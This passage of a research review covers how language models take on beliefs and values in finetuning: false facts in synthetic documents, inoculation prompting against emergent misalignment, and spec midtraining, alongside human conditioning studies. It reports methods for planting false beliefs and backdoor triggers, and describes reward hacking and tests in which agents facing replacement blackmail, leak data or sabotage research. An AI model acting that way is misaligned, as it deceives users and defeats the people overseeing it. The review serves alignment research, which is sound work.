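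Pretraining is a problem for this account, because it should already have taught the model that well-known institutions are more reliable than anonymous text. The effect of that lesson may be too small to detect when a false fact is repeated so often. Each definition in the tag experiments was a single short sentence that the model saw 10 times in the second stage, whereas the synthetic documents repeated each false fact over about 20 million tokens. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so comparing sources within that range might reveal a difference that is hidden after 40,000.

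### False facts in the prompt

All of these labels work better when the text is in the prompt. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues placed each definition directly before the question, the model relied on definitions tagged as reliable and ignored those tagged as unreliable. A model can apparently use a label to interpret text in its prompt but fail to use the same label when it is trained on that text.

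Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, compared the two situations more closely. They put a false fact in a special tag in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, and counted the model as believing the fact only if it acted on it without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the original model met this standard only 9% of the time. When it acted on a false fact, it almost always cited the prompt.

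They then finetuned the model on synthetic documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in the tag before it, and tested the model on facts it had never seen. The belief rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. In one example, the system prompt stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user asked how old Apple was, the model presented this date as a memory in its reasoning and answered that the company was 28 years old.

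The researchers also decoded the model's internal activity into words and counted those related to falsity, such as "wrong" and "incorrect". These words came up often when the original model processed a false fact in its prompt. After finetuning, they came up about as rarely for false facts as for true ones. The model therefore seems to have learned to treat the contents of the tag as true internally, not only in its answers.

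Even so, when a user insisted twice that reliable sources contradicted a fact in the prompt, the finetuned model gave it up more often than models trained on that particular fact did. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, cited the prompt as its source more often. After similar training, it acted on the false facts about 90% of the time, but in at most 20% of cases it did so without citing the prompt.

In a side experiment, Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on the documents alone, and it also endorsed false facts when the tag was absent, in 56% of cases even at the lowest learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update). They prevented this by adding ordinary conversations in which the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant. Stating the fact in the prompt made the documents more predictable but didn't confine the belief to prompts with the tag. So predictability alone probably doesn't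 explain why an instruction to pretend protected Llama, although the models and training formats were different.

### How close is the parallel with people?

A model that believes statements labelled false only superficially resembles a person whose evaluation follows a pairing despite the stated relation. The models gave the false answer when asked directly, whereas people's direct answers mostly follow the relation.

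In the closest human experiment, Peters and Gawronski labelled statements about strangers as true or false, and even participants' spontaneous reactions followed the labels. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the participants saw a separate label for each statement, while the models read thousands of long documents, each with one warning at the top. People who read 40,000 articles with the same disclaimer might also stop noticing it.

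The models also seem to have learned more than a pairing. A link between cakes and 450°F might be enough to complete a recipe, but it's hard to see how it would lead a model to reason about the maintenance costs of bakeries. A model that ignored the warnings had apparently learned the claim without its qualifier. This corresponds to the middle row of the table of Orvane articles, where false praise would improve the company's reputation, whereas a co-occurrence effect would damage it.

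Slocum and colleagues did find something closer to an association in another test. Models trained on the synthetic documents alone brought up the implanted fact even when answering questions only distantly related to it. When asked what false information they had recently learned in finetuning, some models named the implanted fact, but they named it about as often when asked about true information. The topic had become more prominent regardless of its truth, as would happen if training had merely linked it strongly to other topics.

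Changes in training also affected prominence and belief differently. The researchers greatly reduced the unwanted mentions by mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model didn't have to predict, but neither change did much to weaken the model's belief in the fact. Finetuning on the same documents may therefore have two effects, one on what a model believes and another on what it readily mentions.

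### From facts to values

Slocum and colleagues say they didn't test normative beliefs. The easiest way to extend the findings to values is through factual beliefs. If articles labelled false convince a model that Orvane commits fraud, and the model already condemns fraud, it should judge Orvane more harshly without learning a new value. This assumes only that the model combines the implanted fact with a value it already holds, much as it combined the false baking temperature with what it knew about ovens. The belief would also be easy to implant because Orvane is invented, so the model knows nothing that contradicts the accusation. The warnings should therefore do little to protect Orvane's reputation.

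Concluding that a model could be taught that fraud itself is acceptable requires stronger assumptions. The model would have to store a moral opinion in much the same way as a factual claim about cakes. Opinions would also have to differ in something like plausibility, so that the model resists "fraud is fine" as much as it resists an inverse cube law, but hardly resists an opinion about an obscure question of etiquette. Developers deliberately train chatbots to express certain values, which could make those values harder to change than beliefs about ordinary facts. It could also make them easier to change, if the values belong mainly to the assistant persona and the new training alters that persona.

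Another problem is that the label "This document is false" applies to the events in a story, and a reader who knows the story is invented can still come to admire its hero. A warning that the opinions in the document are wrong would be a closer equivalent for values, but none of these three studies tested one.

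## Can an instruction change what is learned from the same examples?

Slocum and colleagues' models learned false facts from documents labelled false, but not from conversations that began with an instruction to pretend. An instruction might also change which values a learner learns from a set of examples. Psychologists have tested this with people, and some have given people the instruction without the examples.

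### Pairings that never happen

In *Dissociations between Learning Phenomena do Not Necessitate Multiple Learning Processes*, De Houwer, Mattavelli and Van Dessel (2019) played people the sound of a woman screaming. They then said that one of two nonsense words, Morag or Struan, would sometimes come just before the scream and the other never would. Participants saw each word once, without a scream, and rated how much they liked the words.

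On a scale from −10 to +10, the 181 people in the first experiment rated the word announced with the scream −0.90 on average and the other word 1.08. The announcement accounted for about 14% of the variation that nothing else in the analysis explained (η² = 0.14), which psychologists conventionally call a large effect.

Giving people different odds let the researchers check whether they disliked the word only because they expected a scream. Those who read that the scream would follow the word 80% of the time expected it more than those who read 50% (6.43 against 5.22 on a scale from 1 to 9), but they didn't dislike the word any more. De Houwer and colleagues take this as support for the idea that liking depends on believing that two things occur together, not on how well one predicts the other.

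In *Evidence Suggestive of Uncontrollable Attitude Acquisition replicates in an Instructions-based Evaluative Conditioning Paradigm*, Corneille, Mierop and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can resist the influence of a pairing they have only been told about. They showed 188 people 24 unfamiliar products and said that 12 would later appear with pleasant pictures and 12 with unpleasant ones. They told one group to like the products that would appear with pleasant pictures and dislike the others, and told the other group to do the opposite. Everyone then rated the products without seeing any pairings.

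People who had to reverse the influence of the pictures managed it only weakly, with an effect size of 0.08, compared with 0.47 in the other group. Using a multinomial model much like Heycke and Gawronski's, the researchers also estimated that the instruction to like or dislike determined about 36% of the answers, and the announced pictures about 30% of the rest, regardless of the instruction.

Hütter and Sweldens had earlier found this kind of leftover influence in people who saw the pairings. Corneille and colleagues describe it as some of the most convincing evidence for automatic links, because the pictures seemed to affect people against their intentions. But if the influence also appears when nobody sees a pairing, it's weak evidence that seeing pairings creates links. Someone who has to reverse an impression may first need to work out the normal impression, and may later remember that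 one by mistake.

The experiment still included some pairings, though, because the products stayed on the screen for two and a half minutes under a heading that contained the word "PLEASANT" or "UNPLEASANT". Corneille and colleagues think it would be bold to assume that people merely register which words in an instruction occur together. That assumption is more plausible for a language model, which learns from both instructions and examples as strings of tokens.

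### Statements against pairings

Kurdi and Banaji (2019), in *Attitude Change via Repeated Evaluative Pairings Versus Evaluative Statements*, directly compared the two ways of changing an attitude. They taught 2,201 volunteers to prefer one category to another, such as an invented people called the Niffians to another called the Laapians. Some volunteers saw 37 pairings of the categories with good or bad pictures. Others read which category would appear with which kind of picture, but never saw the pairings. A third group read the statement and then saw 20 pairings, and a control group saw good and bad pictures without the categories. All four groups spent the same amount of time on their task.

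The researchers then measured attitudes with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), scoring each successive set of ten trials to see how they changed during the test. Positive scores indicate a preference for the category that the volunteers had learned to prefer. The control group's scores are negative because the researchers always taught against the preference that most people started with.

| Group | Start of the test | End of the test |
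|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.37 | −0.22 |
| Pairings | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Statement | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Statement, then pairings | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Statements had the larger effect at first. In Kurdi and Banaji's fitted model, the statement group started 0.59 above the control group and the pairings group 0.34 above it. Both effects then faded, but the effect of statements faded faster. In the table, the statement group's lead over the control group shrinks from 0.57 to 0.31, and the pairings group's from 0.32 to 0.21. The researchers describe learning from pairings as stable, which is a little generous because the control group's score also drifted towards zero.

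In another experiment, 606 people took the test 15 minutes after learning. The differences from the control group were now 0.40 for pairings, 0.34 for statements and 0.44 for both together, with no reliable differences among the three. (Many more people had dropped out of the control group than out of the others, so comparisons with it are less secure.)

Kurdi and Banaji also tested whether an explanation changes what people learn from identical pairings. They showed 1,365 people the same kind of series of 20 pairings, and told them either that the pairings revealed something fundamental about the two invented peoples or that a computer had generated them at random. People who heard beforehand that the pairings were random still formed attitudes, but weaker ones. When the explanation came after the pairings, it made no detectable difference. The evidence that timing matters is only suggestive,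 because the difference between hearing the explanation before and after was no longer reliable when the researchers included people who misremembered the pairings.

These results are a problem for a purely associative theory. In older theories of this kind, links form slowly, depend on experienced pairings and are largely unaffected by verbal information. They give no reason to expect an IAT effect from a pairing that people have only read about. Another experiment by Kurdi and Banaji is also hard for them to explain, because four pairings, lasting ten seconds in all, changed attitudes about as much as 24 did. Finally, the scores of the group that read a statement and then saw pairings faded as fast as those of the people who only read the statement. If pairings make an attitude last, this group should have kept its attitude as well as the pairings group did.

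A dual-process theorist can explain this, because in Gawronski and Bodenhausen's model a belief can also create or strengthen a link. Reading that Niffians will appear with flowers makes a person think of the two together, which may be enough to link them. Kurdi and Banaji accept that this explanation is compatible with their results, but they prefer a propositional theory because it needs only one process and rules out more possible results. They acknowledge, though, that current propositional theories don't explain why telling people afterwards that the pairings were random made no difference.

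### The same code for a different reason

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes behaved harmfully in ways that had nothing to do with code, such as praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. On eight selected questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow bad behaviour to broadly bad behaviour.

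They also made two control datasets. In one, the assistant wrote secure code. In the other, it wrote the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned. Since the insecure answers were identical, only the requests can explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant needs no bad intentions to give flawed code to a teacher who asks for it, but probably has some if it secretly gives that code to an ordinary user.

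Models trained on the teaching control can still give misaligned answers in some contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. But when they surrounded each question with text about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned on average, even though the text said the answer would contain no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without this text, so the text alone didn't cause the misalignment. In GPT-4o the effect was tiny, at 0.3%.

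### Asking for the trait in advance

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the idea behind the teaching control into a general method. They instruct the model to show the unwanted trait during training, then remove that instruction for the test.

Their simplest experiment used short maths problems with correct answers that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on these and then gave it unrelated requests in English:

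| Instruction during training | Spanish in the test | Capitals in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | Almost never | Often |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | Yes | Almost never |

The model learned the trait that the instruction left out, but asking for Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well. This didn't happen with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The method also worked when the two traits never appeared in the same answer. After training on a mixture of Spanish and French answers, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When only the Spanish training answers came with the instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

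Tan and colleagues then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: the insecure code, examples of reward hacking (getting a good score on a task by cheating), and a set containing only unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow habit. For instance, they kept writing insecure code even without the instruction.

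To find out whether the meaning of the instruction mattered, the researchers compared four versions on the insecure code:

| What the instruction contained | Did it prevent broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| The assistant is malicious and evil | Mostly |
| The assistant's code often has a subtle error, but it is otherwise helpful and honest | Mostly |
| The assistant writes code, and is otherwise helpful and honest | No |
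| A meaningless string of characters | No |

Only the instructions that described the bad behaviour worked. A related experiment mixed secure code with insecure code that appeared only when the user's message contained a secret trigger. An instruction that the assistant was evil whenever it saw "an unusual token" protected the model, even though the instruction didn't identify the token. An instruction that simply called the assistant evil was much less effective, presumably because it described the data poorly, as half the answers were fine.

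### How naming a trait could contain it

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, and so leaves less pressure to change the model in general. If the model gives the next training token a probability p, the update pushes up that token's score by an amount proportional to:

push = 1 − p

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.02 after an English maths problem. Training on that word pushes the model towards it with a strength of one minus the probability, or 0.98. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to the prompt, the probability might be 0.95 and the push 0.05. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the remaining errors are mostly about capitals, and training corrects those.

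Several results support this. While training Qwen2.5-7B with the Spanish instruction, the researchers tracked how likely it was to give certain answers without that instruction. Capitalised English answers quickly became very likely, while the probability of Spanish answers without capitals soon stopped rising. The researchers also taught the model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a request for Spanish, because the model had learned what to expect from Bob. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than a request for capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

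Dubiński and colleagues provide further support by varying how predictable the training data was. Models trained with an inoculation prompt were more likely to misbehave later under similar prompts if the training answers had been harder for them to predict.

But predictability before training can't be the whole explanation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions that draw out a trait more strongly tend to protect against it better. Yet some instructions that made a model flatter users about equally often differed greatly in how well they protected it. Tan and colleagues also found that instructions mentioning "malice" worked better than ones that only mentioned being "evil". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that, before finetuning, instructions to be harmful often fail to produce harmful answers, perhaps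 because the model refuses. In those cases the instruction can't have made the bad answers much more likely at the start. It could still help if training links bad answers to a malicious assistant more easily than it changes how the model behaves everywhere.

The unpopular tastes are especially hard to explain by predictability, because being evil has little to do with liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nonetheless perceives bad intent in these answers, and that the instruction accounts for it. Another possibility is that villains and internet trolls have odd tastes in the training text, so the word "evil" makes such answers somewhat more likely without the model inferring anyone's intentions.

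### A reason or a cue?

A model might use the instruction to infer why the example was produced, or it might only learn the instruction as a cue for the trait. Suppose someone finetunes a model on glowing praise of Orvane, with the instruction "You are paid to promote Orvane" before every answer. If the model infers the reason for the praise, it learns little about Orvane's merits, since a paid promoter would praise Orvane whatever its merits. If it learns a cue instead, it praises Orvane when it sees the instruction. In both cases the model could give a balanced answer when the instruction is missing, so the usual test of inoculation doesn't distinguish them.

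A better test is to tell the model "You are not paid to promote Orvane." If the model learned the reason for the praise, its answers should be balanced. If it learned only to respond to the old instruction's wording, it may praise Orvane, because the new instruction shares most of those words.

In one such test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so in nine out of ten runs. But when the researchers put the same instruction back, it called itself Hitler nearly every time. It also did so at substantial rates after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", and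 after "When roleplaying, be funny!", although with that last prompt the model never called itself Hitler in some runs and did so 90% of the time in others.

They found something similar with insecure code. Models inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction gave misaligned answers after harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI," while the original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code didn't. Tan and colleagues had already been surprised to find that a prompt describing the kind of code a model writes could bring back its broader misalignment.

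Cues that were not in any instruction can have the same effect. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, it gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The model had tied bad behaviour to the subject of fish, although the training data included no reason for the poison.

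The results with opposite instructions are the strongest evidence that the instruction acts as a cue. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with invented capitals, models trained on plain statements predicted the same city after "is" and "is not". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes another case, where the training instructions contained an invented word for a kind of quarantine. On test questions similar to the training data, the rate of misalignment was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt and 0.51 with a prompt about quarantine. Negating the instruction often still produced misaligned behaviour, though this varied widely between training runs.

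However, the meaningless string failed to protect models trained on insecure code, even though it came before every training example and so was as reliable a cue as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". If models could tie a trait to anything that regularly appears with it, both should have worked. The result for the instruction that mentioned an unusual token without identifying it is also easier to explain if models use the instruction's meaning.

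The most plausible explanation combines propositional and associative learning. During training, the model already understands the instruction, just as it understands "prevents" in a prompt, and this understanding determines whether the instruction can account for the bad answers. But training also works partly by storing an association in the weights between those answers and prompts that look like the instruction. This would explain why an instruction has to describe the trait to work in training, and why an instruction that rejects the trait can later bring it back.

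This doesn't show that the model inferred anyone's motives. "You are Bob" worked because the model had learned that Bob speaks Spanish, and an association between Bob and Spanish would be enough for that. The teaching control is better evidence that a model inferred motives, but it might also have learned from ordinary text that insecure code in a security class rarely comes with hateful opinions.

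### How well the protection holds

The strength of the cue depends on the instruction and on the training answers. When Dubiński and colleagues inoculated the Hitler data with a different instruction, to answer as a well-known person from the 20th century might, the persona disappeared in every run and came back only when the prompt was very similar to that instruction.

They also tried training models on their own answers, which should already be fairly predictable to them. They told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies and to be truthful and helpful about everything else, then finetuned it on the lies it produced. Without that instruction, or with one that asked for right answers, it gave no misaligned answers. With the exact instruction from training, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, even though the instruction explicitly asked it to be helpful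 on those questions. The rate was 21.6% after training on another model's lies. Training on their own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. Including the reasoning that led to each answer reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

Inoculation also requires developers to know which trait they want to avoid. They would be unlikely to write an instruction about malice for a dataset of unusual musical tastes unless they had already discovered that training on it makes models misaligned. The protection may also weaken with longer training, as it seemed to in two settings in preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction, and suggest mixing in examples that give the model practice at following instructions.

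## Do models generalise values better when the training text explains them?

Developers use an inoculation prompt to stop a bad trait from spreading beyond the training examples. But they need a good value to spread to new cases, because they can't write an example for every situation a model will meet. The cases it spreads to also give a clue about what the model learned.

Suppose a model trains on conversations in which the assistant always recommends Orvane, a security software company, over its rivals. A model that learns pairings comes to favour Orvane, and should also favour similar things, such as another security firm with a similar name. If the training text explains that Orvane deserves the recommendation because it protects people from theft, a model that learns claims can apply that reason elsewhere. It should approve of someone nothing like a software company, such as a retired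 teacher who warns her neighbours about telephone scams, and disapprove of a security firm that secretly sells its customers' bank details, although that firm is a lot like Orvane.

Neither case would be decisive on its own. A sentence about a teacher and scams shares many associations with "Orvane prevents fraud", and the word "secretly" already has bad associations. It would be more convincing if two models were trained on the same examples with different explanations, and each generalised in line with its own explanation.

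### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment like this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Some AI companies write a long document about how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. They usually teach it by finetuning the model on example conversations in which an assistant behaves as the document requires. Li and colleagues added an earlier stage, model spec midtraining, which trains the model on machine-written documents that discuss the spec (a use of synthetic document finetuning). These documents cover what the model should do and why, and the conversations then show an assistant doing it.

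In the experiment, the training conversations expressed only tastes in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Someone could have these tastes because they value affordable things, because they value American things, or because they just like those cheeses. The researchers trained one copy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on documents that explained the tastes as a preference for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained them as a fondness for America. They then trained both copies on the same conversations.

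The copies generalised the tastes differently. The affordability model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the America model agreed with more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the conversations were identical, they can't explain the difference. A model that learned from them only to associate cream cheese with approval would have turned out the same in both cases.

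The documents alone might still have caused the difference. To check, Li and colleagues trained other models on the same documents and then on general instruction-following, with no conversations about cheese. These models showed the intended values less than the models trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations. The cheese conversations therefore seem to have activated or strengthened a value that the documents had connected with them.

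But the documents could have made that connection without teaching the model a reason for it. They repeatedly mention a taste for cream cheese alongside a taste for affordable things. If this links the two tastes, strengthening one through finetuning might strengthen the other, even without the word "because". *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes the cheese result in roughly this way, as a new association between previously unrelated traits.

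In one experiment, researchers trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on about 19,000 documents saying that models that cheat on tasks tend towards consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right. They then taught the model to cheat by rewarding it for passing faulty tests on coding problems. Afterwards it gave consequentialist reasons for its moral judgements much more often. Learning to cheat had no such effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. A learned association between cheating and consequentialism would be enough to explain this, whether or not the model understood one as a reason for the other.

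Documents saying that the model likes cream cheese despite its low price would help separate the two explanations. They would mention the cheese and the price just as often, but a model that understood them would have no reason to prefer cheap furniture.

### An email agent that is about to be replaced

Li and colleagues also tested whether their method prevents serious misbehaviour. In these tests, a model handles a company's email and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. The model can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

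The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model that knows only part of a situation shouldn't trust its own argument that the end justifies the means. Each finetuning conversation was a single question and answer, which is very different from a long task in which the model uses tools and comes across a temptation to preserve itself on its own.

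The table gives the percentage of tests in which the models misbehaved. The comparison method, based on a technique called deliberative alignment, trains a model on conversations that include written reasoning about the spec, but not on the documents.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68 | 54 |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
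| Documents, then conversations | 5 | 7 |

The documents alone also did much less than the combination. Li and colleagues conclude that understanding a spec and seeing examples of it in practice complement each other.

They then varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models that had read the documents did better than models that hadn't at every size, and needed between 10 and 60 times fewer conversations to do equally well. On Qwen3, however, conversations with written reasoning eventually caught up, and both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero. The test may have become too easy to show any remaining difference. It is also possible that enough worked examples of reasoning teach a model much the same thing as documents about the reasons. (The researchers trained only one model at each size, so small differences between sizes mean little.)

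### Rules with reasons and rules with more rules

These results compare training on documents with training on fewer or no documents, so they don't show whether the reasons in the documents mattered. Li and colleagues tested this separately using three specs with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many detailed subrules and was as long as the second. They generated the same amount of training text from each spec.

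Both additions made the models misbehave less often than the bare rules did. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and counted cases of what they call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets one of its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The percentages were:

| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with reasons | 2 | 0 |
| Rules with more subrules | 12 | 2 |

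Reasons worked better than subrules here, and since the lengths were equal, the advantage didn't come just from adding text. Policy misuse is also where reasons should help most if models learn values propositionally. If a model has learned that a rule against leaking data exists to protect customers, it should have a harder time arguing that the rule requires a leak.

But the subrules also improved generalisation, even though they didn't state any reasons. Perhaps the models inferred the purpose of a rule from its many special cases. A simpler explanation is that the subrules covered more situations, some of which resembled the tests. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations.

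### Behaving well and explaining why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of misbehaviour in Anthropic's models. Its tests gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average.

The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of similar scenarios that tempted the assistant to misbehave. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted, and trained the model on these. Misconduct fell only to 15%, even though every example showed the right behaviour in nearly the same situation as the test.

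The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the assistant's prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI, be open about uncertainty and oppose deception. They removed this instruction before training and again kept only the responses that resisted. With the instruction, the assistant was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation and its own values, whereas before it had often just carried on with its task. Training on the best set of these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%.

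Both sets of responses show an assistant doing the right thing, so the good behaviour alone can't explain the difference. The amount of data doesn't explain it either, because the researchers found similar results when they repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 responses in each set. The researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning, so the reasoning in these responses was part of the answer a user would see.

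### Advice for other people

Training a model on examples that resemble a test may teach it only how to pass that test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user, not the assistant, faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a number, asks what went wrong when an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests who should take part in the decision.

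The table summarises the results for Claude Sonnet 4. Rewriting the questions and the answers were two steps in producing the advice dataset.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
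| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the questions | – | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the answers | – | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about temptations like those in the test. The model trained on the advice also did best in a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on temptations like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

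This is some of the best evidence that models can learn principles from examples. If a model only learned to associate particular temptations with refusals, practice at refusing them should have helped it more than training on advice about other people's problems. Still, the advice and the tests were both about ethical dilemmas, so an association between such dilemmas and careful, law-abiding language could carry over from the advice to the tests.

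The last row of the table is harder to explain if models simply learn values better from text that gives reasons. In the final step of producing the dataset, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Without this step, training on the advice hardly helped. But the original answers probably also contained a fair amount of ethical reasoning, because they responded to ethical dilemmas and the assistant had been instructed to follow the constitution when writing them. The content of the advice and the quality of its arguments seem to have mattered more than whether it included reasons at all.

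Kutasov and colleagues also mention training the model on well-behaved answers that followed an instruction to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals. They found that misconduct fell further, even though the instruction contained no ethical reasons. This is inoculation in reverse, since the instruction makes good answers more surprising and training should therefore push the model harder towards them. Part of the benefit from any set of responses might depend on how far they differ from what the model would have written anyway, and thoughtful answers may differ more than routine ones.

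### Documents and stories about Claude

According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic wrote the constitution to explain its intentions and the reasons behind them. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on machine-written documents about the constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. A large set of these documents, together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later training that rewarded harmless behaviour, and that training reduced misconduct further.

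The researchers added stories because a narrator can describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, with an inner monologue in which the AI sets boundaries or stays calm under criticism. None were specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

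Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories were necessary, and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work. Their explanation is partly about personas. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were continuing a story about another AI. Stories about good AIs may change how the model predicts AI characters will behave. It could learn to make these predictions from the characters' actions, without understanding or accepting their reasons.

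Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution more accurately also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. This is evidence against models memorising the constitution without adopting its values. But these models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved their recall and their behaviour separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap. This suggests that a model can learn a claim about Claude's values without fully treating those values as its own.

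### What else reasons add to a text

Text that gives reasons is usually longer and more varied than text that doesn't. It also contains more moral vocabulary and may be better written. Any of these differences could help a model to generalise.

Length is the easiest explanation to rule out, because Li and colleagues used the same amount of training text for every spec. Variety is harder to rule out, because Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents also helped models use false facts, without any moral argument. Subrules also make the text more varied, so comparing reasons with subrules partly controls for variety. Reasons prevented policy misuse better than subrules did, which is some evidence that they add more than variety. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had measured policy misuse with a fixed test. They read the models' reasoning instead, and a model trained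 on explanations may also learn to write more acceptable explanations.

The comparison with subrules doesn't control for moral vocabulary. A document about why an AI should accept being replaced is likely to mention the AI together with words such as "trust", "honesty" and "humility". A model that learns only which words appear together would come to connect the AI with those words, and might give more honest and humble answers. To test this, researchers could keep the reasons but attach them to the wrong rules, for example by giving the argument for accepting replacement as the reason for keeping customers' data secret. A model that relies on the arguments should learn less from this mismatched version than from the original, while a model that relies on vocabulary should learn about as much from either.

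The most serious problem for *Teaching Claude Why* is that Claude may have improved the reasons, the recommendations and the tone all at once when it rewrote the advice. Training a model on rewritten recommendations without the explanations would show how much the explanations contributed.

### Attempts by other researchers

Anthropic's staff took part in both of the main studies, so results from elsewhere are especially useful. Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Finetuning on conversations that displayed the desired traits improved the model's behaviour on all four safety tests, which were unlike the training conversations. Training on documents beforehand improved its behaviour on most of the tests. These results support the methods, but the researchers didn't compare documents that gave reasons with documents that didn't.

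They also found the documents difficult to use, and for weeks got no benefit from them. Early models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. One problem was that a model could learn a behaviour without learning when to use it. The researchers wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification of unclear requests, but after training it asked for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but almost all of them ended with a question to the user, so the model could predict them well without distinguishing unclear requests from clear ones. It had learned something closer to an association between requests and questions than a rule about when to ask.

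OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result from training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents. The documents describe AIs that choose to behave well and explain why they rejected the alternative. After further training in reasoning, the model did no better on realistic tests of AI agents than a model not trained on them. The result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because these documents were about AIs in general rather than a spec for that particular model. But it shows that describing good choices and giving reasons for them isn't always enough to improve a model's behaviour.

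The benefits may also fade. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that the advantage from their value documents disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. Kutasov and colleagues' improvements lasted through training with rewards, but that training targeted harmless behaviour, so it was an easier test of whether the documents' effect would last.

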